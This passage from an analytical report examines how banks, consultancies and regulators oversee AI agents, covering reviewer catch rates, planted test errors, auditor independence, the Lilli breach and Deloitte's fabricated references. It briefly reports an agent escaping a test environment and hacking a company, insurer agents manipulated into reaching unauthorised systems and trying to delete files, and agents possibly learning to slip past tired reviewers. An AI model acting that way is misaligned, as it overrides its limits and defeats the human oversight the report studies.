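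They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives the user a result to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise an action, often partway through a long plan. This distinction is fair for a programmer supervising an agent for an hour, but it applies less well to a clerk checking a single country code.

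### From programmers to bank staff

Bank reviewers should have some advantages over programmers in checking an agent's work. Checking may be their whole job, while a programmer who gets a permission request is usually trying to finish something else. Reviewers can often look up the right answer to a payment correction, but code can fail in ways that nobody thought to test. If the bank enforces approval in its payment system, reviewers can't switch it off as Claude Code users can. They may also be disciplined for approving a bad payment, whereas Anthropic's testers risked nothing.

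Other differences make the bank's problem worse. A reviewer who sees 1,200 nearly identical corrections can more easily stop paying attention than a programmer whose requests vary. Managers may also set targets for speed. While arguing for combining people with AI agents to fight fraud, Argenti told American Banker that people are "very easy to fool" and that their instincts weaken after lunch or towards the end of a shift. The same weakness affects people who review an agent's work.

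It therefore seems reasonable to expect bank reviewers to become less attentive too, but not to apply the 13.6% figure to them. Their catch rate could be far higher on simple corrections and perhaps no better on a long summary of a money-laundering case. The difference between commands and plans in Anthropic's data also suggests that banks should ask people for fewer, more meaningful decisions. For example, an adviser may consider one large transfer carefully but barely look at the fortieth routine one.

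### What a weak checkpoint still does

Even a reviewer who misses most errors can stop an agent that makes the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose a software update causes the agent to get every correction wrong, and the reviewer has a 13.6% chance of noticing each error. The chance of missing 20 in a row is 0.864 to the power of 20, or about 5%, so at 30 seconds per item the reviewer would very probably catch the problem within ten minutes. Without the checkpoint, the agent could have submitted the whole day's work by then. This assumes that missing one error doesn't make the reviewer more likely to miss the next. If the screen hides the problem, as it did with the second York, the reviewer may miss all 20.

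Some errors are also much easier to see than others. Of the 24 errors in the earlier example, reviewers might catch 95% of 12 obvious ones and 45% of 12 subtle ones. The average is still 70%, but almost all of the seven errors they miss are subtle. A bank may therefore be right to rely on a checkpoint for obvious errors and still need another control for subtle ones.

A checkpoint also makes a named person responsible, which can encourage care and gives a customer or supervisor someone to question. But holding that person responsible is unfair if the bank gives them six seconds to check the work and leaves the relevant fact off the screen. The manager who set the pace and the team that designed the screen should then share the responsibility.

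Finally, the bank can use reviewers' approvals and rejections to improve the agent. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this can backfire if tired reviewers approve whatever is easy to skim and the developers treat approval as success. The next version may then learn, without anyone intending it, to get past reviewers by writing confident, easily skimmed summaries.

### Measuring the catch rate

An override rate is hard to interpret because it depends on both how often the agent is wrong and how many of its errors reviewers catch. In the example, reviewers reject 17 of 1,200 proposals a day, or 1.4%, and miss seven errors. They would also reject 17 if the agent got 14% of proposals wrong and they caught only a tenth of the errors, but then 151 errors would pass every day.

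Seeded errors remove much of this ambiguity. The bank plants proposals it knows are wrong among the real ones and counts how many the reviewers reject. Airports similarly add images of fake weapons to X-ray scans. Mitchell and colleagues call such planted errors "canaries" and suggest that missing one could trigger a break, a change of task or more training for the reviewer.

Suppose the bank plants ten errors a day for 20 days, 200 in all, and reviewers reject 140. Their measured catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 63% to 76%. The bank can use this rate to estimate how many real errors reviewers miss. If they find 17 real errors a day, the agent is probably making about 17 ÷ 0.7, or 24, so they miss about seven. The test adds only five minutes of review a day. A smaller test would be much less precise. If reviewers rejected 14 of 20 planted errors, the interval would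 be about 48% to 85%.

The planted errors have to be as hard to spot as the real ones. If the bank planted only obvious mistakes, reviewers might catch 95% of them, and the bank would conclude that one real error was passing each day when the true number was seven. It is better to copy mistakes the agent has made, including ones like the York payment that reviewers approved. The payment system must also discard any planted error that a reviewer lets through, or the test will cause real losses.

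Review times can help show when reviewers are paying less attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for reviews that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complicated. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that staff can game the measure. For example, a reviewer who is expected to spend 30 seconds on each item can leave the screen open for that long.

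The same authors recommend that reviewers shouldn't benefit from approving the output. At BNY, the manager who reviews a digital employee's work is also responsible for training it, according to Robin Vince, quoted by Almazora. That manager knows the agent well but also has an interest in its success, so the arrangement doesn't fit this recommendation well. Someone outside the team should choose the planted errors and count how many the manager misses.

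## How do consultancies control the agents they use and sell?

Large consultancies have a conflict of interest similar to that of BNY's managers, but it extends across the whole firm. They use agents on confidential client work, sell agent software and advise clients on how to control it. The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) also audit companies that may have bought the software or followed the advice.

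Consultancies advertise their own use of the products they help clients adopt. In June, Microsoft and KPMG jointly announced that KPMG would manage its own agents with Microsoft's Agent 365 and help clients manage theirs (Microsoft, 2026). On Microsoft's online marketplace, KPMG offers to set up Agent 365 with an approach "informed by client-zero experience", meaning that KPMG was its own first customer. Rajendra Prasad of Accenture told Salesforce, which supplies agents to Accenture, that being "customer zero" is Accenture's "number one credential".

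A consultancy that uses the products it sells learns about their faults, but when it describes its own controls it is usually also selling something. In June KPMG said only that it "will adopt" Agent 365, so a customer might ask how many months of experience it has as "client zero".

### When the adviser is also the auditor

Independence rules restrict what a firm may sell to companies it audits, partly because of what auditors call a self-review threat, where they have to assess their own firm's work. For example, if KPMG designed the approval rules for a bank's payment agent, its auditors would later have to decide whether they could rely on those rules when checking the bank's accounts. If they found that clerks had approved payments without reviewing them, they would be criticising their colleagues' work. The KPMG release ends with a notice that some or all of the services "may not be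 permissible for KPMG audit clients".

On 7 April, EY (2026) announced agents for its own audits and, in the same release, AI services for "audit and non-audit clients" that cover governance, risk management and controls. Offering these services to audit clients may be consistent with KPMG's notice, because an auditor can usually assess a client's controls but not design or run them. Assessment and design can be hard to separate, though. If an auditor's report lists eleven gaps in a bank's approval rules and the bank closes them all, the bank has more or less adopted its auditor's design.

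The UK has an extra safeguard, introduced in 2020, under which the Big Four agreed to separate their UK audit practices from their other work. The Financial Reporting Council, which supervises UK auditors, considers all four materially compliant in its *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026). It fully assessed two of them this year and relied on attestations from the other two. Across all the audit firms it inspected, it found ethics or independence problems in 36% of the inspections that covered the subject, down from 53% a year earlier. Those problems didn't necessarily involve AI, but they show that independence rules need testing like any other control.

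Sharing an AI platform with clients makes it harder for a firm to keep its auditing separate from its consulting. EY's undated case study describes an agent platform for both its own staff and its clients. It says that assurance teams, the part of EY that does audits, help provide governance and auditability "across the entire stack". EY would need to make sure that these teams don't later audit a client whose controls depend on the platform.

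EY and KPMG also build their platforms with Microsoft, so a bank that asks either firm whether Microsoft's agent controls are good enough is asking a Microsoft business partner. McKinsey and Accenture don't audit company accounts, so they avoid the self-review threat, but they too sell what they recommend.

### What the firms say about their own use

A consultancy has to keep its clients' information separate. It may advise two rival banks, and an agent that could search all the firm's information might put one bank's plans into a presentation for the other. When McKinsey (2023) introduced Lilli, its internal AI platform, it described hundreds of "data stewards" who remove confidential client details from material before colleagues can search or share it.

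This is a sensible control, but removing a client's name may not be enough to hide who it is. A note about a US bank with $59 trillion in custody would still identify BNY. Conversations with Lilli presumably also contain client details that no steward has removed. Shibu reports in *McKinsey Is Using AI to Create PowerPoints* that Lilli is the only AI platform where McKinsey's staff may enter confidential client data.

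PwC's and KPMG's statements about client data mostly describe what the firms offer clients. PwC promises users of PwC One, its platform for tax, advisory and assurance services, that it will use a client's data only to help deliver that client's services. KPMG (2025) says that clients can keep full control over how their data is stored and processed on Workbench, its agent platform. In these statements, neither firm explains what stops an agent from reading one client's files while it works for another. A firm could test whether its safeguards prevent this by planting a fake document in one client's files and having a team working for another client ask the agent for it in 100 different ways.

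Statements about logging also tend to describe products. PwC's *Agent OS is evolving*, a page about its software for running agents, says that the use of security keys is "fully auditable". PwC also runs the software internally, according to The Consulting Report's *PwC Launches Enterprise AI Agent Operating System*. But the product's ability to keep a log doesn't show that PwC's own teams keep complete logs or that anyone reads them. KPMG's statement does concern its own agents, but in June the firm was still only planning to monitor them through Agent 365.

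KPMG has said more about approval before release. In June 2025 it said it had assessed every agent and tool on Workbench against a ten-part framework and given each a "Trusted AI stamp". It also holds a certificate under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certificate is stronger evidence than the stamp because an outside body, BSI, awarded it. But it covers KPMG's management system and doesn't show that any particular agent gives correct answers.

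Accenture first gave Microsoft's Copilot to 300 senior leaders in August 2023 and extended it to 2,500 people in January 2024. Accenture's *From AI to Agentic* (2026) lists governance and responsible-use compliance as part of the first stage. Releasing software gradually limits how many people a fault can reach, although Copilot was then an assistant rather than an agent. Accenture's *How Public Safety Leaders Can Build Trust in AI Agents* recommends four layers of control that define, enforce, monitor and explain what agents do. This is advice to clients and doesn't show that Accenture controls its own agents this way.

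The firms rely on their staff to check the agents' work. EY says its audit approach will maintain "the fundamental role of human judgment", and PwC says its professionals apply "judgment, oversight, and accountability" to the AI's analysis. Neither phrase identifies who is answerable. For a UK company audit, this is fairly clear because a named partner signs the report, however many agents helped. For advisory work, the client may have to ask which partner checked the result. Deloitte was most informative about its own review when it apologised for a report on which staff hadn't followed the process.

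### What the agent counts include

The agent counts that consultancies publish differ by a factor of a thousand. McKinsey's count comes from its chief executive, as reported in IBTimes UK's *The 50/50 Future*.

| Firm | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | 25,000 | "AI bots" in use alongside 40,000 people |
| EY | Over 50,000 | Agents in "experimentation and development" over nine months |
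| KPMG | 50, plus nearly 1,000 in development | AI assistants and chatbots on Workbench in June 2025 |
| PwC | Over 250 | Agents running internally on PwC's own software |

EY's figure includes experiments, so it can't be a count of agents at work. KPMG separates finished software from unfinished, but counts agents and chatbots together. Market Realist describes McKinsey's 25,000 as "AI agents" rather than bots, but either term might cover a consultant's saved instructions for formatting slides.

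These numbers limit how closely a firm can review each agent. If EY had spent an hour reviewing each of its 50,000 agents, it would have needed about 33 full-time reviewers for the nine months. A firm of 400,000 people could staff that, but an hour isn't long to test what an agent can access and how it fails. EY doesn't say in its case study how many agents it rejected.

### The weakness in McKinsey's Lilli

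Outside evidence about these firms is limited, and each case tests only one control. The Lilli case tests whether the software around a language model keeps out unauthorized users.

In March 2026 the security company CodeWall reported that its autonomous agent had gained unauthorised access to Lilli. According to the AI Incident Database's *McKinsey & Company* page, CodeWall said its agent could read and change data in the live system, and that the weakness exposed internal chats, files, user accounts and prompts. McKinsey (2026) replied on 11 March that it had confirmed the vulnerability and fixed it within hours. It said an investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, had found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party accessed client data or confidential client information.

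The reply doesn't address CodeWall's claims about McKinsey's own chats, staff accounts or prompts, and it neither confirms nor denies that an outsider could have changed anything. D'Angelo notes in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that CodeWall didn't publish the exact details needed to prove its account independently.

McKinsey's finding of "no evidence" is only as reliable as Lilli's logs, and McKinsey doesn't say how complete those logs were. Gaps like those in Microsoft's Copilot logs could have hidden an intruder's access.

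An intruder who could change data would be more worrying than one who could only read it. Reading Lilli's prompts would reveal how McKinsey instructs the model, but changing them could alter the answers that thousands of consultants receive. McKinsey could check for changes by comparing the live prompts with a copy that Lilli's own systems can't edit.

D'Angelo, whose company Promptfoo makes tools for testing AI software, considers the incident an ordinary application-security failure rather than a case of someone tricking the model. That seems right, given the public facts. The ordinary software that enforces limits on agents needs protection too. The incident doesn't show how carefully consultants check Lilli's answers.

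The weakness in Lilli makes one of McKinsey's earlier claims look too strong. McKinsey said in its case study of Lilli that staff could be confident that "all interactions and data are secure". The case study describes Lilli about a year after its launch in July 2023, so the weakness may have appeared later. Even so, a firm can report which attacks it has tested for and when, but it can't know that everything is secure. McKinsey also offers clients a version of Lilli's architecture, and it didn't say in its reply whether their versions had the same weakness.

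### Deloitte Australia's refund

The Deloitte case is a test of human review as a control on AI output. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations contracted Deloitte to review a system used to enforce welfare rules, originally for about A$440,000. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025; the amount is in US dollars) describes alleged AI-generated errors in Deloitte's report, including references to academic work that didn't exist.

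A researcher noticed the errors, and on 26 September 2025 a corrected version replaced the original of 4 July. *Deloitte to pay money back to Albanese government* (Willison, 2025) quotes a news article saying that Deloitte had admitted using generative AI to help produce the report. Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000, about 22% of the contract's original value, according to CFO Dive.

In a letter to the department on 14 October, Deloitte (2025) apologised and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed on this occasion." In an auditor's terms, Deloitte admitted that its controls failed in operation. It didn't describe the processes in the letter, so outsiders can't judge whether they were well designed. Nor did it state how often staff skip them. If staff skip review on one report in ten, rather than one in 10,000, the failure was more than a lapse and the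 firm barely had the control at all.

Checking 150 references at three minutes each would take seven and a half hours, which is very little on a contract of this size. Unlike the reviewer of the York payment, anyone checking Deloitte's references could have found the problem by searching. Deloitte could also use software to look up every reference and hold back a report until a person has dealt with any it can't find.

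The public accounts refer to generative AI but don't establish that Deloitte used an agent. An agent that searched for sources and drafted chapters would need the same check, probably on more text. The researcher could read this report, but most consulting reports stay with the client, who has to find any invented references without outside help, so few such errors become public. The absence of similar stories about other consultancies is therefore weak evidence that their reviews work better.

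### Do audit firms know whether their tools help?

Audit firms use software to pick out unusual transactions and gather evidence. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how the Big Four, BDO and Forvis Mazars certify that these tools are reliable and suitable for audits. All six firms tested whether tools worked as intended, though some of their processes lacked formal written policies. Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations in their certification templates.

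After release, the firms mainly counted how many audit teams used the more common tools, typically to manage licences. None formally measured how the tools affected audit quality.

A firm could start by running the tool on the original data from 60 old audits in which people found a significant error in the accounts. If the tool found 45 of the errors, its catch rate would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 63% to 84%. The firm would also have to count false alarms, because a tool that flagged every transaction would score 100%. The test wouldn't cover errors the auditors had missed, but its results would be a better basis than a usage figure for deciding whether to keep the tool.

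The missing measurements don't show that the tools made audits worse. The FRC gathered most of its information in 2024, from the firms' answers, their documents and a small sample of tools, and the firms' monitoring may have improved since. The review didn't test agents. At the time, the firms used generative AI for things like chatbots rather than for gathering audit evidence.

The FRC has since published guidance that does cover them, which it describes as the first from any audit regulator (*Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies*, 2026). In the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), a firm certifies a tool for a particular use, so approval to summarise board minutes wouldn't automatically cover contracts. The firm also chooses where to put human checkpoints, which the FRC calls control points, in the agent's work. It may recertify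 the tool if an update materially changes the tool's performance.

In an FRC example especially relevant to audits of agent controls, an AI tool assesses a company's controls one by one and adds up the results. It may overstate how well the controls work because nobody asked it to look for weaknesses they share. It would be the same mistake to approve phone number changes and password resets separately, without considering how they work together.

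In another example, an AI tool summarises board minutes and the auditor still reads the minutes to check the summary. This protects the audit but limits the time saved. The FRC allows firms to review less when a tool performs consistently well in tests, so the quality of those tests matters. It says only that monitoring after release "may provide valuable information", so a firm could follow that wording without measuring whether its agents improve audits.

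It is also unclear how much audit work agents do. In July 2026 the FRC wrote that agentic AI was "expected to emerge in the near future" in audits, although EY had announced a global roll-out across 160,000 audits three months earlier. EY's figure covers the audits on its platform, whether or not agents gathered evidence in them. Accounting Today's *EY embeds AI agents into audits* lists tasks such as requesting information, drafting review notes and summarising documents. The FRC may not count these tasks as agentic auditing, or EY's UK practice may be lagging behind the global roll-out. EY expects the technology to support all audit activities by 2028.

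EY and the other audit firms will rely on human review as agents take on more of this work. The FRC's inspections suggest that review is usually adequate at the Big Four, where at least 89% of inspected audits at each firm needed no more than limited improvements. But when audits go wrong, common causes include senior staff who join too late or are too close to the detail to challenge the work. If agents finish files faster, those reviewers could have more time for each file, or they could be given more files to review. If firms record which audits used agents and for what, inspectors could compare the results.

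## What have supervisors and independent researchers found?

Researchers who study AI agents can't inspect firms' files as the FRC does, so they rely on developers who agree to talk. Financial supervisors can see much more, but they mostly publish anonymous examples. Their findings are both useful for checking what banks and consultancies say about themselves, because most of these authors don't sell agents.

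For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed the teams behind 20 agents and surveyed 306 people who build them. They analysed the 86 survey responses that described a system in production or a pilot. The work ran from April to November 2025 and covered many industries, but 44% of the 69 systems whose field was known were used at least partly in finance or banking.

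### Short runs and fixed workflows

| Finding | Source |
|---|---|
| 68% of agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% take fewer than five | 60 survey answers |
| 16 of 20 agents follow a fixed workflow | Interviews |
| 15 of 20 teams evaluate their agent without a formal benchmark | Interviews |
| 74% of systems rely on people to evaluate outputs | 31 survey answers |
| 3% of developers rank governance as their top challenge | Survey |

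Respondents could skip questions, so the 74% amounts to only 23 systems. Even if those who answered were a random sample, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 57% to 86% for the 74% figure and about 56% to 79% for the 68% figure.

Shorter runs give an agent fewer chances to make a mistake. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a single mistake spoils the result, a ten-step run fails about 10% of the time and a hundred-step run about 63%. But limiting the number of steps doesn't limit the damage a single step can do. The agent that changes rent payments, for example, could send money to a fraudster in only four steps.

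In a fixed workflow, developers choose the order of the tasks and the model works out how to do each one. For example, one agent in the study helps clinicians get approval from insurers. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. Only one of the 20 agents explored freely, and it did so in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its mistakes couldn't reach the live system.

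Research prototypes in the same survey ran for many more steps. Pan and colleagues think developers reduce an agent's autonomy as they prepare it for real use. That seems likely, but prototypes may also attempt harder tasks, and prototypes that need long runs may never reach production.

The step counts may already be too low, because the interviewed teams used models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, which are well out of date. Better models could make longer runs practical. However, in the UK survey of October 2026, 80% of financial firms had deployed agents, but only 2% said they gave them a high degree of autonomy. That survey didn't count steps, but it suggests that financial firms still keep their agents under close control.

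### How the teams limit and check their agents

Several teams described using software to limit what their agents can do. One agent investigates software failures and writes a report for an engineer, but it can't change the live system. Other agents can make changes in a sandbox, where rule-based checks examine the changes before they go into production. One team lets its agent reach the production system only through an intermediate program, much like the controlled adapter in SCBX's design.

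Another team gives its agent the same permissions as the person using it. This stops employees from using the agent to open records they aren't allowed to see, but it also gives the agent all of their access.

The interviewed teams said they put correctness ahead of security and relied on designs such as read-only access to keep the agent safe. But an agent that can only read may still include one customer's details in an answer to another, and 69% of the surveyed agents retrieve confidential data.

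The 74% figure for human evaluation covers experts, operators and users who judge whether an agent's outputs are correct, and some of them do this during development. It therefore doesn't show that a person checks the work of 74% of agents before it takes effect.

In this study, a benchmark is a set of tasks with known right answers. Instead of using one, most of the interviewed teams compared versions of the agent on live work, asked users for feedback or monitored the results. The insurance team often learned of a mistake only when it led to a financial loss or delayed a patient's approval. A benchmark is one of the simplest ways to measure an error rate, so some firms may publish no error rate because they've never measured one.

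Some teams have a second model score its confidence in each output. Experts check the low-scoring outputs and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. The random sample gives them some chance of finding mistakes that the second model scored highly, such as choosing the wrong York.

The 3% for governance probably reflects who answered more than how well firms govern agents. The respondents were developers, and 38% put technical performance first, while 17% chose compliance. A bank's risk staff might rank these differently. Developers may also think of approval steps and access limits as ways to make an agent reliable, while a risk manager would call them governance.

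### Who took part

Pan and colleagues started with teams in their professional network and looked for others from there. Some companies' policies would have stopped their teams from taking part. They shared the survey through events, an online course and social media, so it mostly reached people already interested in agents. Six of the 20 interview cases were pilots, and all 20 are anonymous, so readers can't check what happened to them later.

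Pan and colleagues also relied on what the teams told them and didn't audit the systems, though they say they are pursuing direct audits as a follow-up. If a team believed its agent was read-only but had given it a login with write access, the study would record the agent as read-only. The researchers advise against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

Some of the authors work for the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo or for IBM, which sells agent software. Both companies helped fund the research, as did Accenture, Google, SAP and others. However, the interviewers had no affiliation with the organisations they interviewed. The results also do little to promote agents, since most of the systems were simple and closely supervised.

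A bigger problem for judging controls is that the researchers looked for successful deployments and had no comparison group of failures. If 16 of 20 abandoned agents had also followed fixed workflows, the workflows wouldn't explain why the successful agents succeeded. The study is good evidence of what developers say they do, but much weaker evidence that these practices prevent harm.

### The UK's examples and its statement on agents

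The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, gives examples of good practice and areas for improvement, drawn from the FCA's contacts with industry, its supervisory work and its AI Lab, which includes a scheme called AI Live Testing. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) reported earlier that the FCA was also collecting examples through an online survey.

These sources deserve different amounts of trust. A supervisor who has read a bank's logs can say whether clerks approved payments before the agent submitted them, while a firm answering a survey can say only that they were supposed to, unless it has tested the control. Even a supervisor's example may come from a conversation with the firm rather than its records.

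The examples are meant to help firms apply existing rules, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries a summary from the law firm Latham & Watkins. Prickett (2026) reports in *UK FCA publishes report on good and bad uses of AI* that the FCA wants firms to focus on consumer outcomes and resilience. This is a useful shift away from counting policies and committees, because a firm can have many of both and still let an agent give customers bad advice.

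In November the FCA followed with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a statement addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Albu reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) that the FCA is mainly concerned with agents that go beyond giving information to start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. Some products may need FCA authorisation at launch, and others may need it later as they develop.

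For example, an agent that only compares savings accounts might not need authorisation, but it could need it after an update that lets it move the customer's savings. Going from reading to acting, which raises an agent's risk tier inside a bank, can therefore also change its legal position, and whoever approves updates needs to know about both effects.

The FCA also said that agents need clear limits to protect consumers, according to O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026). When a firm uses agents, it and its senior managers remain responsible for meeting its regulatory obligations, as Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports. The 81% of UK firms that rely mainly on suppliers' assurances about the safety of third-party AI are therefore still responsible if those assurances are wrong.

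### Case studies from the Financial Stability Board

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of financial authorities internationally. In June 2026 it published a draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which sets out 12 voluntary practices and includes case studies from unnamed financial institutions. It published the final version in October.

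The draft's most relevant case is a large international bank that uses an agent to detect new kinds of fraud. It works in four steps:

1. The agent looks for suspicious patterns in real time, using data on transactions and on how customers use the bank's digital services.
2. It assesses how serious a pattern is and analyses the context.
3. It proposes a rule that would detect similar activity.
4. The bank's fraud analysts review every new rule and decide whether to approve it.

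This is a sensible point for human review. The analysts make a few important decisions instead of approving each payment, so they should be less prone to fatigue. But a mistake in a rule affects many payments instead of one. If the bank handles 5 million payments a day and a new rule wrongly stops one in 1,000, it will disrupt 5,000 legitimate payments a day. Before approving a rule, analysts should see which of last month's payments it would have stopped.

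According to the FSB, the agent helped write or revise three quarters of the bank's rules against card fraud, and helped cut fraud losses by more than 20% compared with the same six months a year earlier. The three-quarters figure may include minor edits to old rules. The fall in losses could also have other causes, such as the thousands of fraud warnings the bank sends customers each day. Comparing the bank's losses with those of similar banks over the same period would help show how much the agent contributed. The case study doesn't report how many rules the analysts rejected or how many legitimate payments the new rules stopped.

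Another case study does include a quality measure. A medium-sized bank built an assistant that extracts financial data and drafts credit proposals for small businesses. It isn't described as an agent, but people check its output much as they would an agent's. The bank reported "over 80% accuracy" in extracting the data. If that means the share of figures extracted correctly, a proposal with 40 figures could contain as many as eight wrong ones. The assistant prepares a first proposal in 15 minutes instead of more than a day, but people have to spend some of the time saved on checking. A bank may be more willing to publish such an accuracy figure when it isn't identified.

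The most worrying example is in DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). A large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to access unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files. DIGIT doesn't say whether the insurer's access controls stopped these attempts or how many tests it ran. One success in ten attempts would be much more serious than one in 10,000, although an attacker might make 10,000 attempts if each takes little effort. Still, finding these problems is stronger evidence that the insurer's testing works than a statement that its agents are secure would be.

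The FSB's resilience example is also a test. A UK group of firms and public authorities keeps a library of severe but plausible scenarios for the financial sector. In one scenario from the 2026 edition, an attacker uses AI agents to get past a firm's controls, creates false staff accounts and uses them for theft and fraud. A bank that rehearsed this scenario could find out how quickly it can spot such accounts and revoke their access, before it faces an attack like the one on Binance.

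The FSB doesn't inspect banks itself, so its case studies aren't inspection findings. They draw on contributions from financial institutions and their technology vendors, and the FSB's consultation asked whether they adequately showed how firms could benefit from AI. The consultancy RGP complained in its *Response to Consultation* that the draft supported the benefits with detailed case studies but covered the risks mostly in general bullet points. That criticism seems fair for the draft, which needed the sort of detail the life insurer's tests provide.

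### The FSB drops "synthetic employees"

The FSB's June draft recommended that firms adapt their personnel controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees" as they use more of them, an idea close to BNY's digital employee. The FSB removed this recommendation from the final version. It instead says firms should recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways, according to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

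It can still be useful to give an agent its own login and a manager, but comparing it with an employee becomes misleading when managers use the comparison to predict its behaviour. An agent that has handled 1,000 payments correctly might still carry out a request to delete the payment file if the text looks like an instruction, whereas a clerk with the same record will probably notice that the request is odd.

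The final version also calls for clear, risk-based criteria for when an agent must seek human approval. Reuters reports that the FSB strengthened its advice on agents after feedback on the draft and because of growing interest in the technology. Policymakers had also become more worried after several incidents, including one in July in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

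Under the draft's controls for agents that handle money, a person or two separate approvers should authorise any transaction above a certain value. Firms can also keep agents away from payment systems altogether, so a person has to execute each payment. The FSB doesn't set the threshold, which makes sense because £10,000 is a small payment for a custody bank and a very large one for most households. As with refunds, a bank would also need a cumulative cap.

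The FSB recommends looking for reviewers at human checkpoints who consistently approve the agent's recommendations without changes. It also wants firms to investigate agents that search more databases or customer records than a task needs. Both checks use logs that a bank should already have. But to interpret a high approval rate, the bank would also have to plant errors or recheck a sample of approved cases.

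The FSB also recommends that the people who designed and developed an AI system should not be the ones who monitor it after launch. At BNY, by contrast, managers train the digital employees whose work they review.

None of the 12 practices is binding, but the law firm Skadden expects them to influence supervisors (*The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026). A bank that ignores them may therefore eventually have to explain why.

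### The position in the United States

The US guidance on model risk management still leaves a gap for agents, although the OCC's November framework gives examiners a way to assess them. Malka Sprung, founder of GOLDAi, argues that the gap covers less of an agent than it might seem. In a paper submitted with GOLDAi's *Response to Consultation*, Sprung writes that banks should look at what each component does. Sprung has a commercial interest in the subject because GOLDAi has a prototype that authorises agents' actions.

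On this reading, different rules could apply to different parts of one payment agent. A statistical model that scores fraud risk might still fall under the model guidance, while the language model that reads the email would not. The code that enforces a payment limit would come under the bank's ordinary software controls. This split is reasonable, but three teams could each approve their part without anyone testing the whole agent. They might then miss that the language model can leave out the detail the fraud score depends on.

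Banks can also use a framework that the US Treasury released in February 2026. More than 100 financial institutions helped develop it, and it contains 230 control objectives. Sprung notes that it isn't binding but that its reference guide includes examples of controls and of effective evidence for them. These examples could help a bank prepare for an examination. The framework provides no results from banks, though, so the public can't use it to judge how well their controls work.

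### Why examples give no rates

Supervisors can get much better evidence than they publish. According to the FSB's draft, a bank's board may receive performance reports, audit reports, and accounts of failures and how the bank dealt with them. A supervisor can ask for these. It can also interview the clerks who review an agent's work, compare the agent's log with the payment system's, and do the same at other banks.

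Supervisors usually publish examples without naming the firm. Confidentiality encourages firms to be open with their supervisors, but it also removes most of what readers need to judge how common a problem is. Suppose a supervisor inspects 40 banks, finds that agents at three of them can open records they don't need, and publishes one case as poor practice. The example would read the same if the supervisor had found the problem at 30 banks. To calculate a rate, readers need to know how many banks the supervisor inspected and how many had the problem.

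The way supervisors find examples also affects how well those examples represent all firms. FCA (2025) planned two groups of about five to ten firms for AI Live Testing, all of which had to apply. Firms that volunteer are probably more careful than average, whereas supervisors may visit other firms because they already suspect a problem. An equal number of good and bad examples from these two sources wouldn't mean that half of all firms do well.

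Small groups can also leave out firms with common faults. If one firm in ten had a particular weakness, a random group of ten would include no firms with that weakness about 35% of the time, and a random group of 20 would include none about 12% of the time.

Anonymity also makes it hard to follow up. A bank cited as an example of good practice in October could have a serious incident in March, and readers wouldn't know it was the same bank.

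Supervisors could publish rates without naming anyone, as the FRC does when it reports the share of its inspections that found ethics problems. The FCA has committed to publishing an evaluation of AI Live Testing, which could include how many firms tested agents, how many found that a control didn't work, and how many fixed the fault before launch. So few firms take part that these figures wouldn't represent the whole industry, but they would show whether testing finds problems.

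### How this compares with firms' own accounts

Independent researchers and firms broadly agree about how agents work. BNY's payment agent follows a fixed sequence and then passes its work to a person, much like the typical agent in the study by Pan and colleagues. In both the SCBX design and the FSB's fraud example, an agent can propose something but can't put it into effect alone. These similarities make it more believable that firms build agents this way.

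These findings are weaker evidence that the controls work, because the researchers and the FSB also got much of their information from firms. EthicAI, a British company that sells independent assessments of AI, argues in its *Response to Consultation* that what organisations attest to can differ from what an assessor observes. EthicAI would benefit if banks bought more assessments, but the gap is plausible, since Deloitte Australia's staff didn't follow the firm's own review process.

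The accounts differ most on autonomy and testing. BNY executives have described "autonomous AI agents" that work a case from end to end, while most of the developers in the study said their agents stop for a person within ten steps. Both could be true, since a short case may take only a few steps. But someone who read only the firms' descriptions would probably imagine far more independence than most of the agents in the study had in 2025.

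Firms also publish far more about time saved than about errors. Pan and colleagues found the same preference among developers, 80% of whom built agents to increase productivity and 12% to reduce risk. The researchers point out that time is easier to measure. A bank can time a payment correction on the first day, but it may not learn the correction was wrong until the payment comes back three weeks later.

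## How far can a vendor-reported case study be relied on?

A vendor-reported case study is usually good evidence that a firm uses a product, but poor evidence that the firm controls it well. The vendor chooses which customer to feature and the customer approves the text, so neither has much reason to include an error rate.

### The usual weaknesses

Vendors mostly publish successes. OpenAI ends its case study of BNY by saying that more than a million businesses are "achieving meaningful results" with its products. If only one in a thousand of them did unusually well, OpenAI could publish 1,000 accurate success stories that reveal nothing about the typical customer. Disappointing projects seem to be common. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) cites an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives in which only one in four AI projects delivered the promised return.

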